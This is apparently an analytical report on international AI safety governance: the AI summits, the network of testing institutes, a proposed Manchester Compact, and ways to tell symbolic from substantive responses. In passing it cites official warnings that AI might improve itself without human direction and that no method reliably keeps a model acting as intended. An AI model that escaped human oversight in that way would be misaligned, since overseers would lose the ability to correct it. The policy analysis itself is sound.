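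The scientific report is easier to credit to Bletchley. The governments at the summit commissioned it, and it has since become the *International AI Safety Report*. Without the summit, scientists would still have reviewed the evidence, but probably not with so many governments nominating experts. The report makes it harder for a government to dismiss a danger as one scientist's speculation, though it doesn't lower the risk itself.

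By the Paris summit, the focus had shifted away from safety. France called the meeting an "action summit", and the largest announcements concerned investment. Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, but this is ambiguous evidence of a retreat from safety, because the government complained that the statement did too little on national security. The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, made a similar shift. Its 2023 code of conduct included testing for biological threats, but its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", according to Kraus.

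President Trump's election was only part of the reason. Kraus points out that France had proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models, then opposed binding rules for them in late 2023, a year before the election. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, had warned that the Act could kill the company.

India organised the Delhi summit's programme around people, the planet and progress. The declaration had broader support than the Paris statement, with both the American and Chinese governments endorsing it, but it contained no binding duties. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI, which some already did, and to improve tests in more languages. Those tests could help safety, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi.

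The wording of these declarations was a poor guide to the technical work. Safety nearly disappeared from the speeches in 2025, but that year the British and American institutes found flaws that developers repaired, and the EU published its Code of Practice. That work may have depended on budgets and mandates from the earlier summits. If so, declarations affect technical work after a delay, and some of the harm from the years when leaders said less about safety has yet to appear.

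### The network of institutes

Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent at Seoul to link their institutes. They planned to share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor incidents. Kenya had joined by the time the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, but Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, were not among the founding members. In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became the coordinator.

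The joint tests are the most useful result. Members ran the same tests on the same models and learned that small differences in method could change the scores. This matters because a developer whose model passes in one country and fails in another can cite only the pass. A few institutes would probably have compared methods anyway, since Britain and the United States had agreed to work together before Seoul, but the smaller ones would have had less chance to take part.

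*AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published by the OECD, identified three obstacles early on. Test results may contain commercial or military secrets, institutes have different legal mandates, and some countries cannot afford the necessary specialists. Institutes also have different levels of access to models. One that can examine a model's internal workings may find problems that another would miss if it could only type in questions, so the two cannot simply compare their conclusions.

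The network didn't protect its coordinator, the British institute, in September 2026, when the White House asked two developers to withhold new models from it. Members had agreed to cooperate, but nobody had a duty to keep access open. The network is a modest substantive response where it improves tests (moderate confidence), but there is little sign that it has changed any developer's release.

### The Manchester Compact

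Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the members to agree on four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

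The announcement fits the reassurance argument badly. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He also asked the AI Security Institute to publish its briefing, a letter in which the institute's directors wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Two days later, Britain's AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). A government that mainly wanted to calm people is unlikely to have chosen these messages. The proposal could still be politically useful, because it presents Burnham as the leader who saw the danger.

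The letter also points to a problem with the first guardrail. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, no developer can promise that it will. Governments could treat that guardrail as a research goal or as a reason not to release certain models, and the two readings would lead to very different compacts. Incident reporting is easier to define precisely, since the EU's Code already sets deadlines in days. Independent checks would require a right of access, which Britain itself lacks. The fourth guardrail is too vague to check.

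India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made a similar appeal at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. He called for a global framework based on transparency, human oversight and safeguards against misuse, according to MIT Sloan ME's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. A year later the G20 had no such framework. Under the American presidency, it instead produced the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), in which countries pledge to train workers "on a voluntary basis". The compact puts no safety duties on developers.

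Burnham's chances depend heavily on the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both. Washington opposes new oversight bodies. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that the British government is also divided over how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Because the G20 works by consensus, Britain may have to choose between a weak text that everyone accepts and a stronger one among fewer countries. If the United States or China stayed out, the stronger text would not cover some of the most important developers.

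Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did as prime minister after the 2008 financial crisis, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board at their 2009 London summit. The Board coordinates standards that national regulators enforce, and has no legal power over banks itself. An AI compact could work the same way through the existing institutes, without a new body, but most G20 countries have no regulator that could make a frontier developer comply.

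For now the compact is a symbolic response, because it is a proposal without a text. Whether it will become substantive is very uncertain, and these events should change the verdict:

| Date | Would favour the substantive reading | Would favour the symbolic reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the G20 summit in Miami, December 2026** | The British institute publishes its promised standards, with tests that an outsider could apply | No standards, or only principles |
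| **By mid-2027** | Britain introduces a bill on access to models, or several governments do so together | The government cites the negotiations as a reason to wait |
| **At the Manchester summit, November 2027** | A text with named duties, deadlines and a way to check them | A text that endorses the four guardrails and sets up further talks |
| **By November 2028** | A developer delays a release or gives testers access that it had refused before | Countries report only meetings and joint statements |

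### Trusting the form

One mistake an assessor can make is to assume that a familiar-looking institution works. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development projects fail, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the form of a successful institution without its function. The idea comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes have the colours of venomous ones and predators avoid both.

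*Looking Like a State* (2013) argues that aid donors encourage mimicry when they reward governments for visible reforms. Uganda, for example, adopted anti-corruption laws that earned close to full marks from an international monitor, but corruption remained widespread. The government had a strong reason to pass the laws, which donors could see at once, but much less reason to prosecute powerful people.

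A government that wants to look responsible about AI can copy the British institute in the same way. It can appoint a director, join the network and publish a research agenda in a few months, but building a team able to break a frontier model's safeguards takes much longer. Copying isn't necessarily bad, since a new institute has to start somewhere and may develop the skills later. It is a warning sign when an institute keeps adding titles, partnerships and strategies but has never found anything a developer had to fix.

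Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but left out much of the method, which produces only "a veneer of safety". Engineers need to know how much risk society will accept before they can use test findings to determine whether a system is safe enough. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for instance, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

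Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses and regard extinction risks as speculative, a view many AI safety researchers reject. Their point about borrowed terms does not depend on that view. When a government says testers have red-teamed a model, an assessor should ask what result would have stopped its release. If nobody can name one, the test could not have affected the decision.

The best remedy is evidence from people inside. A former tester, a developer's safety engineer or an official who attended the release meeting can often say whether a finding changed anything. It helps to ask about a particular event, such as the last time the institute's advice delayed a company by a week, and then to ask someone on the other side about it. Testimony is strongest when it goes against the speaker's interest, and by that standard the British directors' letter is mixed evidence. A frightening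 letter may help their institute get more money, but they also told the prime minister that current safety methods, which their own institute works on, have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

### Dismissing a programme too soon

The other mistake is to call a programme empty because it has not yet produced visible results. In April 2024, about six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let Britain's institute test their models before release, so a critic could reasonably have called the Bletchley agreement a failure. By the end of that year the institute had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and a year later developers were describing fixes that followed from its findings.

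An assessor can avoid this mistake by setting a date for the review and giving only provisional verdicts until the dates in the evidence grid. An 18-month review of what the British institute had delivered would have fallen in May 2025, late enough to include its first tests. If a programme's defenders ask for another year, they should say what has changed since the start and what the extra year will produce. The assessor should be much less willing to grant a second extension.

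Secret programmes are harder to judge. Bletchley Park, where the 2023 summit took place, was the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War, and the public did not learn what its staff had achieved until the 1970s. An outsider in 1943 would have found no published results and could easily have concluded that the work was a waste of money. A lack of published results doesn't show whether a secret programme is working.

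People with security clearance can do part of the checking. A parliamentary committee, an auditor or an inspector could read the classified files and publish short answers to a few fixed questions, such as how many models officials tested before release, how many serious findings they reported and how many of those the developers fixed. None of these numbers would help an attacker much. If a government refuses even this, the verdict should stay "not publicly verifiable", and the refusal is modest evidence that the response is symbolic.

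The two mistakes also have different costs, which depend on the decision at hand. Suppose a legislator may drop an AI bill because a testing institute seems to make it unnecessary. If wrongly trusting the institute would cost three times as much as wrongly doubting it, the legislator should rely on the institute only when the probability that it works exceeds:

3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

Now suppose a finance minister may close the same institute. Its specialists would leave and be hard to replace, so wrongly closing it might cost three times as much as wrongly keeping it. The minister should then close it only if the probability that it works is below:

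1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

An assessor who puts the probability at 60% can therefore recommend both keeping the institute and passing the bill. The ratios are invented, but the two decisions need different amounts of evidence, and a single label of "symbolic" or "substantive" would have hidden that.

Assessors can also be stubborn, so before the review date they should write down a realistic result that would change their minds. An assessor who cannot name one is no longer weighing the evidence. Someone who thinks the network of institutes is empty might agree to reconsider if two members jointly found a flaw and a developer fixed it. Someone who admires the network might agree to lower their opinion if another government cut off a member's access and the other members did nothing.
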